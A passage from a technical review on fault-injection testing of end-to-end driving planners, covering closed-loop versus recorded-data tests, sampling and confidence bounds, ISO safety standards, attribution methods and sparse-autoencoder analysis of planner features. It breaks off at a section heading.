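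Averages can hide rare but serious failures even when all sensors work. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) studied the planner DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes from 0 to 100. DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 but scores zero in 653 of the 12,146 scenes, because its planned path hits something, leaves the road or goes the wrong way. If a sensor fault turned another 121 scenes from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by only one point, but the number of zeros would rise by almost a fifth. A fault report should therefore give the mean, the number of severe failures and the results for the worst few percent of cases.

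### Recorded data, simulation and a real car

A tester can run thousands of open-loop tests overnight. The tests are exactly repeatable, since the healthy and faulty runs differ only in the injected fault. However, the car's mistakes don't affect what it encounters later in the test.

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their van with the same fault. They first blacked out LTF's two side cameras while a person drove, and LTF's planned path stayed close to the driver's, with a median distance of 0.77 m. They then let LTF drive a 143 m route with a right turn. It had completed all five trips with all three views, but with the side views black it left its lane within 50 m on both trips. Two trips on one route is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a moderate open-loop error does not guarantee safe driving.

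Lambertenghi and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 72 camera and lidar corruptions. They applied them first to a 128-second recording and then, if they could be computed fast enough, to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a city street. For the car's camera-based steering network, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, none of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. Simulated raindrops caused more than twice the average offline error of heavy image compression. The car completed its route with raindrops at the highest severity, but oversteered and failed with compression at the three highest levels.

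So a tester can use open-loop results to add suspicious cases to the closed-loop list, but shouldn't use them to strike cases off it.

Object detection scores measure the fault response even less directly. Older benchmarks such as 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt corrupt recorded data and measure how well a detector still finds objects. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to partly blocked cameras, radars and lidars. These tests are useful to people who build detectors, but a detector that finds 19 of 20 objects scores 95% whether it misses a parked car across the street or the car directly ahead. An end-to-end planner such as VAD may also make little use of its own detections.

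Detection scores can be a poor guide to how the car will drive, even when the planner does depend on detections. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a modular lidar system of this kind. One way of thinning out the lidar points reduced its detections by 26% on average, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Random noise on the points belonging to detected objects reduced detections by only 6%, but the car had a collision at all three severities. During the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and came back, which hardly affects an average but can be enough to cause a planning error.

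In a real car, each image or scan has to be corrupted before the next one arrives. Lambertenghi and colleagues had 33 ms per camera image, but one published snow model needed about 36 s per lidar scan. For safety, testers also keep speeds low and do few runs. In simulation, crashes do no damage and testers can repeat a scene as often as they like. But the simulated sensors and traffic may differ from real ones, so a few real drives are a useful check on a large set of simulated tests.

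### Thirteen failure modes in simulation

Tao and colleagues used fault injection to train and test their camera-lidar planner, VG-SAF. They programmed eight camera faults: lost signal, patches of noise, flare, dirt on the lens, low light, motion blur, ghost images and colour shift. The five lidar faults were jamming, returns that drop out depending on distance, a blocked wedge of the scan, dust-like false returns and measurement noise.

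Each injected fault comes with a mask that gives the damage at every pixel, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The severity K is the average of the mask, expressed as a percentage. Dirt that completely covers a fifth of the image has a K of 20%, and so does a haze with damage of 0.2 at every pixel. During training, the network learns to estimate a higher unreliability V where the mask shows more damage. The fusion stage then multiplies the features from each area by exp(−ηV), where η is a positive number that the network also learns, so a higher V always means less weight.

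Tao and colleagues ran the closed-loop test on CARLA's Longest6 benchmark, which has 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They excluded these routes from the training data. For each route, they drew one camera fault and one lidar fault at random and applied one or both to every frame. They ran the whole set three times. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The table compares VG-SAF with TransFuser, an established fusion planner, and with a simple design that always weights both sensors equally.

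| Faulty sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF has the highest score in every row, but the standard deviations for the two leading planners are 5 to 7 points. If the three runs are independent, VG-SAF's lead under lidar faults is only about 1.7 standard errors, so that result alone could be luck. Its scores are also low in absolute terms. It completed 87% to 93% of the route distance on average, but infractions roughly halved its score.

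The comparison ranks the planners under faults but has no scores for healthy sensors, so it does not show how much each fault changed the driving. It also does not show whether two faults together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For TransFuser, they would do so only if its healthy score were below 44 (32.1 + 36.4 − 24.5). The faults are also drawn at random, so all the faults of one sensor are mixed into a single average. Colour shift raised the network's estimate of unreliability to only 1.1 times the clean value, and Tao and colleagues say that finding out whether this matters for driving would take a separate closed-loop test.

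They also caution that their 13 modes are not a complete model of real sensor failures, and that all their results come from simulation. The modes do not include frozen frames or misaligned sensors, both of which tend to be silent. Every fault lasts for the whole route, so the test does not cover sudden onsets. VG-SAF was also trained on the same kinds of fault, although the test used new routes and random seeds and included some severities beyond the training range.

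### Counting the cases

No test campaign can cover everything. Take a car with 12 sensors, each of which can fail in 5 ways, at 3 severities and for 4 durations. The number of single faults is

12 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 720

There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of sensors. Each sensor in a pair can fail in 5 × 3 = 15 combinations of type and severity, and if both faults share one duration, the number of double faults is

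66 × 15 × 15 × 4 = 59,400

That makes 60,120 cases for one scene and one onset time. At 20 s per run, they would take two weeks on a real-time simulator. With 10 onset times and 1,000 scenes, there would be about 600 million cases.

Testers therefore have to sample, but a purely random sample would include few single faults, because almost 99% of the 60,120 cases are double faults. For example, only 12 cases have mud on the front camera and nothing else wrong (3 severities × 4 durations), and a random sample of 3,000 cases will more likely than not miss all 12. It makes more sense to run all 720 single faults and sample only the double faults, with extra runs for pairs of sensors that share a cable, a computer or a patch of windscreen.

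Suppose a tester does draw 3,000 cases at random and sees no crash. If each run had a crash probability p, the chance of no crash in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. For n = 3,000, it gives a crash rate of at most about 0.1%, so up to 60 of the 60,120 cases in the single scene above could still end in a crash. One crash in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

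The bound covers only the mixture of faults and scenes that the tester sampled. If she left out night driving or frozen frames, the bound does not apply to them. The runs also have to be independent. Repeating one case 3,000 times in a simulator that always produces the same outcome counts as one run. Similarly, testing 100 faults in each of 30 scenes provides less evidence than testing 3,000 separate scenes. If the planner is retrained, the count starts again from zero, because the old runs tested a different network.

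To estimate the risk on the road, developers also need to know how often the faults occur. If a camera freezes once in 10,000 hours of driving, and at most 0.1% of freezes lead to a crash, there should be at most one such crash in 10 million hours. This assumes the tester sampled freezes and scenes in the proportions in which they occur on the road.

### What the ISO documents require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of the problem. Under ISO 26262, developers must identify the hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause and rate each by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. For a frozen camera, developers would have to show that the car detects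 the freeze and reaches a safe state in time, which in the car-following example means starting to brake within 2.6 s. The standard recommends fault injection for testing such safeguards, most strongly at the higher levels. For level D, it sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The bound of one crash in 10 million hours would be ten times too weak to show that a car meets this target.

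ISO 21448 covers problems such as low sun, where nothing is broken. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, test the ones they know, and show that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. The same test bench can inject a freeze to check whether the car copes with a broken part, as ISO 26262 requires, or glare to check whether the design is good enough for the conditions it will meet, which is the concern of ISO 21448.

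ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. Developers have to define what the network must do for the car to be safe, show that their training and test data suit that purpose, and analyse how errors in its output could cause harm. They then combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and continue to monitor the network after release. For the frozen camera, they would have to specify how the planner should respond when the image stops changing, and provide test results showing that the planner responds that way.

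None of the three documents gives a sufficient list of faults, severities and durations for testing an end-to-end planner. Developers have to choose the test cases and justify their choice, and if they leave out frozen frames, an assessor has good reason to ask why.

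## Finding which inputs drove a decision

Fault injection shows how a planner behaves under the tested faults, but not why. To find out why, an engineer can start by identifying the inputs that a particular plan depended on. Attribution methods score each input, such as a pixel or a whole sensor, by how much it contributed to an output. Most of these methods need the output to be a single number, but a planner produces a series of positions. The engineer must therefore first choose a number F to calculate from the plan, such as how much the plan slows the car over the next two seconds. Choosing sideways movement instead may produce different scores for the same scene.

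### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The usual first attempt is a gradient map, which shows where a tiny change in the image would change F the most. Software computes the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ and displays large values as bright spots. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, or about three times the computation needed for a single plan.

Measuring only the effect of tiny changes to an input can hide its role in a decision. Suppose a network brakes by min(1, 2c), where c is again the camera's evidence for an obstacle. At c = 1, the car brakes fully because of the camera, but the gradient with respect to c is zero, since slightly weaker evidence would still produce full braking.

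Integrated gradients solve this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of c = 0, the gradient in the example is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the camera gets credit for all of the braking. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Software approximates the integral in steps, and 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel, so the bodywork of a black car ahead gets no credit, however much the plan depends on it.

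*TuringPAI* (2026) applied integrated gradients to the planned trajectory of a vision-language-action model with seven camera views. In one scene, the attribution map for a new version of the image encoder highlighted a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the map for the other version did. The paper says this "may indicate" an additional cue, which is suitably cautious given that the evidence is two example scenes.

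A related method, VisualBackProp, traces activations rather than gradients back through the network. According to Zablocki and colleagues, it runs in real time inside a car. Bojarski and colleagues used it on PilotNet, their camera-to-steering network, and the resulting maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps are often speckled and hard to interpret. Grad-CAM produces a smoother map from a late convolutional layer, whose features still have the layout of the image. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds up the weighted features at every position, and discards negative totals. The bright regions in the resulting map are those whose features increase F.

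Computing the map again takes one forward and one backward pass, but the map is coarse. For a 160 by 704 image, a layer with 1/32 of the resolution gives a map of only 5 by 22 cells, so a pedestrian far ahead may share a cell with a parked car. The map also discards negative values. If F is the steering angle, with left as positive, the map omits whatever pushed the car to the right, so the engineer needs a second map for −F.

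In 2018, Sauer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicts separate quantities, such as "red light" and "hazard stop", so they could produce a map for each one. Zablocki and colleagues report that Sauer's team argued such maps are better suited to this design than to an end-to-end planner, where a single control output combines the effects of speed limits, red lights and other cars.

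### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. The tester covers one region of the input, runs the planner again and measures how far the plan moves, which shows whether the plan needed that region. Each region requires one run. Occlusion can miss inputs that are redundant. If either of two brake lights is enough to make the car slow down, covering only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

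In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored groups of image regions. They divided the images from six cameras into small patches and searched for a set of patches such that the plan stays close to the original when the planner receives only those patches and changes a lot when they are missing. The search starts with large groups of neighbouring patches and then ranks the patches within each group. Analysing a single moment of driving took about 3 minutes on the planner GenAD, 4.5 minutes on BridgeAD and 21 minutes on UniAD, which is fast enough for accident investigation but too slow for use in a moving car.

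### Shapley values for whole sensors

For sensor faults, the natural unit is often the whole sensor. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among the sensors as if they were players sharing a prize. Let N be the set of n sensors, and let v(S) be the planner's output when only the sensors in S deliver real data and a baseline replaces the rest. The score of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

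To score sensor i, the tester switches the sensors on one at a time, records how much the output changes when sensor i is added, and averages this change over every possible order. The scores add up to the output with all sensors minus the output with none. *SHAPE* (2022) cites a proof that no other scoring method meets this condition and three others: interchangeable sensors get equal scores, a sensor that never changes the output gets zero, and if two outputs are added together, each sensor's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the two.

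Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs, or 8 for three sensors and 4,096 for twelve. This is impractical for thousands of pixels, so software estimates the values by sampling random orders of the inputs, as *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) does for speech recognition from sound and video. Related work in driving has mostly studied perception. *Lidar Line Selection with Spatially-Aware Shapley Value for Cost-Efficient Depth Completion* (2023) scored individual lidar lines by how much they contribute to a depth map. PixelSHAP, the method in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), scores the objects in an image in under a minute, but it explains a model's text answer, which may have little to do with the path the model plans.

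### Attention maps

Many recent planners contain attention layers, which take a weighted average of features from different image locations. An attention map displays these weights, showing where a layer took its information from. Making the map requires almost no extra computation because the network already computes the weights, though some fast implementations do not store them. The map does not show what later layers do with the information.

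Researchers often judge these maps by whether they look sensible. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) scores how much attention falls inside boxes around important objects. This measures how well attention matches human expectations, but not whether the plan depends on those objects. Kim and Canny tested for dependence in 2017 by masking each highlighted patch of the image in turn. They filtered out about 60% of the patches as spurious, according to Zablocki and colleagues.

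*VLG-Drive* (2026) reports a much closer match between attention and what the plan depended on in a newer planner with three forward-facing cameras. When the route command was a left turn, the front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention and the front-right camera 23.6%. For right turns, the shares were 15.1% and 32.8%. When the features at the 5% of locations with the most attention were replaced by the same camera's average feature, the planned positions moved by 0.717 m on average. Replacing an equal number of random locations moved them by 0.066 m, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved them by less than a millimetre. This test covered only 12 scenes, so the match may not hold in others.

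Another method is to change the model's attention to an input and measure how the path changes. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) raised the attention on the vehicle ahead in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. They changed only the last 8 of the model's 36 layers, and the strongest setting moved the path by about 17 cm on average across 50 simulated lane-change scenes. In a separate comparison, changing all 36 layers moved it by 67.6 cm. A single layer's attention map may therefore show only a small part of the effect.

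### Editing one thing in the scene

A heat map marks the important regions of an image, but doesn't show which of their properties mattered. If the map highlights the car ahead, the planner might have responded to the car's brake lights, size or position in the lane. An engineer can narrow this down with counterfactual images, changing one property while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the decision changes.

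Some systems search for the edit automatically. The system in *SAFE* (2023) took a scene that a network had labelled "Stop" and faded out the vehicle in front, which changed the decision to "Go". STEEX, which Zablocki and colleagues describe, keeps the layout of the scene and changes only the appearance of regions, such as the colour of a traffic light. OCTET can also move objects, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Newer generators need less computing. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) tested one on standard image benchmarks in *CounterFlow*. These searches suit a network that chooses between a few labels. With a planner, it is simpler to make a fixed edit and measure how far the path moves.

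Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured how individual objects affected the paths planned by Alpamayo 1. They used an image generator to remove about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes street scenes, filling each gap with plausible background. Removing a red traffic light moved the average planned path by 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one. Cars were the most influential object in 37% of scenes and people in 23%. Some results were odd, such as a tennis racket being the most influential object in one scene.

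The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 generates paths with some randomness, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation is another possible explanation. In three scenes with Alpamayo-R1, Prasad and colleagues found that changing only the seed moved the path by 3.23 m on average, about 30 times the effect of their change to the attention. Panda and colleagues averaged several paths per image, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Tests with edited images therefore need matched seeds and repeated runs on the original input, as fault injection does.

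### Edits that mislead

If a tester covers a car in the image with a black box and the planned path changes, the tester cannot tell whether removing the car or adding the box caused the change. Filling the gap with plausible background avoids adding a box but may leave the car's shadow on the road or its brake lights reflected in a wet surface. A network's decision can also flip after changes too small for a person to notice, so a search for the smallest edit may find one with no meaning for driving. Counterfactual methods therefore require edits to be realistic as well as small.

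An edited image can look realistic but contradict the planner's other inputs. Suppose the car is braking behind another, and a tester removes the car ahead from the front image. The lidar still detects it, earlier frames still show it, and the ego status still records the braking. If the planner continues to brake, the tester might conclude that the car ahead did not matter, even though the planner would not have started braking on an empty road. Zablocki and colleagues give a similar warning about editing a green light to red, because in a real scene the pedestrians and other cars would also be behaving differently.

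However, the contradictory version may be the right one for predicting how the system behaves when a sensor fails, because a camera fault that hides the car ahead leaves the lidar and the ego status unchanged. Removing the car from every input tests what role it played in the decision, while removing it from the camera image alone tests what happens if the camera misses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a design similar to the second, replacing the front image and keeping the past motion and the intended manoeuvre fixed.

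The edits Panda and colleagues made don't match either case well. They blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so their rankings are for a model that was already missing most of its view.

### Why a correct score can give a wrong forecast

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not predict what happens when a sensor fails. For example, under the rule max(c, l), a car brakes if either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle. When both report 1, adding the camera first raises braking from 0 to 1, and adding the lidar then changes nothing. If the lidar is added first, it gets all the credit instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor 0.5, yet braking stays at 1 if only one of them drops to 0.

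A reader could easily take this to mean that losing a sensor would cost half the braking. In fact, losing either one changes nothing, and losing both removes all of it. Two other rules have exactly the same Shapley values and respond differently to the same fault:

| Braking rule | Camera's score | Lidar's score | Braking with one sensor lost | Braking with both lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(c, l) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
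| (c + l)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(c, l) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are the same because a Shapley value is an average, and averaging hides the individual results needed for a forecast. An exact calculation runs the system with every combination of working and missing sensors, so the tester already has the result for each sensor loss before she averages. She should report those results alongside the scores.

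Other methods do no better with the max rule. Suppose the camera reports 1 and the lidar 0.99. The gradient is 1 for the camera and 0 for the lidar, as if the lidar were irrelevant. Occlusion gives 0.01 and 0, as if neither sensor mattered much. The gradient correctly measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion the effect of losing one sensor while the other still works. Only occlusion corresponds to a sensor fault, and it covers just one failed sensor at a time.

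*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) splits the output of a perception network exactly into camera, radar and lidar parts. The method runs the network on all sensors and records how strongly each unit passes on its input. It then feeds in data from one sensor at a time, with zeros for the others, while holding the recorded strengths fixed. This makes the parts add up to the original output, but in a real network these strengths change when a sensor fails.

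For example, a network can compute the max rule as l + ReLU(c − l), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. With both sensors at 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so the method treats it as switched off and attributes all the braking to the lidar. When the lidar fails, the ReLU switches on and the camera produces full braking, although the method attributed none to it. A network that computes the rule as c + ReLU(l − c) behaves identically under every fault, but the method would attribute all its braking to the camera.

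Some faults do not show up in a heat map of pixels. *VLG-Drive* also tested its planner with wrong information about how the cameras were mounted. A 1° error lowered its average NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 87.5, and a 3° error lowered it to 83.0. The images were the same each time, so a heat map made on healthy data would not have shown the difference between the two errors.

### Absence is a choice

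Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all compare the real input with a version that has something missing. The network still needs a value for the missing part, so the tester has to supply a substitute. *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification* (2023) uses a vector of zeros, which for a camera usually means a black image. But a black image is itself an unusual input, and the network may process it much like a tunnel or an unlit road.

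Suppose a black image raises the camera's evidence to 0.4, because the network learned to brake cautiously in the dark. Under the max rule, the car then brakes at 0.4 even when both sensors are treated as absent. The sensors share only the remaining 0.6, so each one's Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the substitute is instead the last good frame, which still shows the obstacle, the camera's evidence stays at 1 and both Shapley values are zero. The Shapley values change with the substitute even though the scene and the network stay the same.

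The same thing happens in real planners. He and colleagues found that removing the front image did more harm than replacing it with random noise, so the camera's apparent importance depended on the replacement. To predict a fault's effect, the tester should use that fault as the replacement, such as a frozen frame for a freeze or a muddy image for mud. Attribution then starts to resemble fault injection and has the same limits.

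### Testing whether a map is faithful

A saliency map that highlights the car ahead looks convincing even if the car didn't affect the planner's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same maps, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image.

Current tests usually change the input instead. In a deletion test, the tester removes regions from the highest-scoring to the lowest and records how quickly the output departs from the original. In an insertion test, the tester starts with an empty picture and adds the regions back in the same order. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

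Yang and colleagues ran both on 1,000 moments from nuScenes and compared their search with two other methods that cover regions. RISE covers random groups of regions, and EAGLE searches more thoroughly and slowly.

| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
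| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The choice of method matters. On BridgeAD, RISE's deletion score is nearly three times EAGLE's. But the comparison favours the two searches, because they choose regions using nearly the same quantities that the insertion and deletion tests measure. It also leaves out gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which an engineer would probably try first.

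The tests themselves are open to dispute. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that different faithfulness measures often rank the same methods differently, and that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, can outscore serious methods. Part of the problem is again what replaces the missing regions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that filling them with a fixed value can distort the result, as can the size of the regions.

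A more useful test for driving would rank the sensors by attribution on healthy data, inject a fault into each, and check whether the ranking matches how much each fault worsens the driving. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *VLG-Drive* made this comparison.

### The case for using them anyway

People who use these maps can reply that they never meant them as forecasts. Kuznietsov and colleagues list inspection, debugging and auditing among the benefits of explanation methods. For these tasks, a rough map in under a second may be more useful than an exact one in 20 minutes. Occlusion works on any planner, even if its developer keeps the network secret, and gradients need only ordinary access to the network's parameters.

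The maps have also exposed errors that ordinary scores missed. In *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom (2024) trained six steering networks and used Grad-CAM to measure how strongly each responded to different parts of the scene. The networks had good error scores, but the maps suggested that three of them had learned nothing meaningful. Two deliberately simple networks had map values close to zero and also did badly on new data, which supports the diagnosis.

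This is a strong argument for using the maps to look for faults in a network, but a weaker one for using them to rule faults out. A strange map also doesn't prove that the planner is bad. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) found that the activation maps of CIL++, a camera-based planner, were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly. Whether the map looks reasonable or strange, the next step is to cover or corrupt the region in question and run the planner again.

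Attribution can also help a tester decide which of thousands of possible faults to inject first. She could start with the sensors and regions that score highest, since a fault there is more likely to change the plan. But as the max rule shows, she should not drop a pair of sensors from the list just because covering each one separately had no effect.

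## Reading the network's internal features

Attribution can show that a plan depended on the pixels around the car ahead, but not what the network computed from them. The network might have detected a braking car, any car, or just a dark shape low in the image. Researchers look for the answer in the activations between the image and the plan. Single units are hard to interpret because superposition can spread one feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

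### Training a sparse autoencoder

An engineer first runs the finished planner on many recorded scenes and saves the activation vector x from one layer. She leaves the planner itself unchanged. The SAE's encoder then computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

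Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and z holds the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², without using labels such as "red light". An SAE limited to 24 features per scene achieves a low loss by learning directions that recur in many scenes, and researchers hope that these correspond to things a person could name. This loss doesn't train features that never reach the top k, so developers usually add a term that pushes such "dead" features back into use.

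A low reconstruction loss does not prove that the features are right. The toy network stores five features as directions 72° apart in a plane. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly those directions but can use only one at a time. When a cyclist appears alone, the activation is (1, 0), so the encoder outputs "cyclist" and the decoder returns (1, 0). When a cyclist and a toll booth appear together, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly along "wet road". The SAE therefore outputs "wet road" with a strength of 0.62 and reconstructs the activation without error. If a sensor fault produced such an unusual combination, an engineer who watched only the reconstruction error would not notice the mistake.

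The number of features is a compromise. Motzkus and Bernhard tried SAEs with 64 to 1,024 features on the planner GTRS and settled on 256, with 64 active at a time. In the larger SAEs, information about the car's speed and acceleration tended to spread across several features, and they saw a greater risk that features would memorize individual scenes.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the scenes in which it is strongest and looking for what they share. Motzkus and Bernhard also used heat maps to trace each feature back to the camera image. They warn that these maps can mislead because a feature may represent the lighting, the general layout of the road or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image. They don't expect anyone to find a clear name for every feature.

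A name based on the scenes that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the other scenes that activate it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. It fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active. The name counted only if it passed the same check on new recordings. But the feature had to be active in only 5% of the cases where the concept was true, so a "bowl grasped" feature could be inactive in 95 of 100 grasps and keep its name. Similarly, a "car ahead" feature becoming inactive during a camera fault doesn't prove that the planner no longer represents the car.

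A feature's name describes when the feature is active. To find out what the feature does, the researcher changes its value in z, decodes the result and runs the rest of the planner on it. Setting the value to zero suppresses the feature, and increasing the value amplifies it, which researchers call steering.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the two kinds of evidence can conflict. In the robot model OpenVLA, amplifying a feature named for a direction of movement pushed the arm that way for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, however, amplifying the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature was active when the arm was about to move along +x, so its name was accurate, but anyone using the name to predict the effect of amplifying it would have got the direction wrong.

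Editing also makes the planner continue with x̂ instead of x, so it loses whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) inserted an SAE into π0.5. The SAE worked on an average of the activations for the coming movement and rebuilt more than 95% of their variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A fair test of an edit therefore compares the edited run with one that includes the SAE but no edit.

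### Features in a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026), a Purdue University team applied SAEs to a planner it had built for the purpose. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route intent (straight, left or right). It encodes the motion and intent in a vector of 384 numbers, and four network blocks then add information from the image, one after another. From the final vector, the planner generates 50 candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The vector is a convenient place to look for features because nearly everything that affects the plan passes through it. Only the car's latest position, speed and heading also enter the trajectory calculation directly.

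The team trained an SAE with 384 features, 24 of them active at a time, on 415,663 of these vectors. The SAE has one feature per vector dimension, so if the planner stores more than 384 features, some must still share an SAE feature.

Many of the SAE's features were often active in the same scenes. The team grouped them by how often they were active together and got four clusters, which it identified as slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although neither the SAE nor the clustering had used intent labels.

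The route intent is an input that the planner writes into the vector the SAE reads. The clusters therefore show that the SAE preserved the intent, but this doesn't mean the planner inferred it from the road. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. The overall accuracy of 98.3% implies that straight driving makes up roughly 78% to 89% of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

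The team then measured how much the features depended on each input. It ran each of 9,000 images with all three intents and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at a steady 5.96 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, or 32.8% including its interactions with the other inputs. Intent, motion history and the interaction between them accounted for the other 67%.

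These shares depend on which inputs the team recombined. Suppose a feature adds the car's speed in m/s to an image term with a variance of 9. If half the runs use a speed of 0 and half use 6 m/s, the speed also contributes a variance of 9, which is half the total. With speeds of 0 and 12 m/s, it contributes 36, or 80%, even though the feature is the same. The 67% is therefore a result for three intents and two histories, and could change with other inputs.

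The recombined inputs resemble those from a frozen camera, because this planner receives one image at a time and a freeze would pair an old image with current motion data. But the variance shares describe only the features, so they don't show whether the planner would make the car brake. The test also included no black, muddy or noisy images.

The team used an image generator to edit 615 scenes, keeping the motion and intent fixed, to find features that respond to particular objects. In one scene, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features and changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Not every edit worked. One added stop sign barely shortened the path even though it was clearly visible, and in another scene the generator deleted parked cars while adding a sign.

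If the features that respond to a red light also cause the stop, amplifying them in an unedited scene should make the planner brake. The team tested this for the features that responded most to three edits: turning lights red, adding stop signs and adding pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The strength of a feature's response to an edit was a poor predictor of its effect on braking (r = 0.172), accounting for only about 3% of the variation.

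Some individual features are much more predictable. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, and stronger amplification generally produced harder braking. However, the team selected it as the best of 340 features, and its effect is not apparent from its cluster. That cluster is associated with fast, straight driving, and the planner braked slightly less than average in the scenes where the cluster was most active. Across 270 features, the correlation between a feature and braking had the same sign as the effect of amplifying it only 56.7% of the time. For path curvature, the signs matched 40.3% of the time, which is worse than chance.

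The study identified some features that control the plan, but a log of active features would not reliably explain why this planner braked. All of the study's tests were open-loop, and none included a sensor fault.

### From features to driving scores

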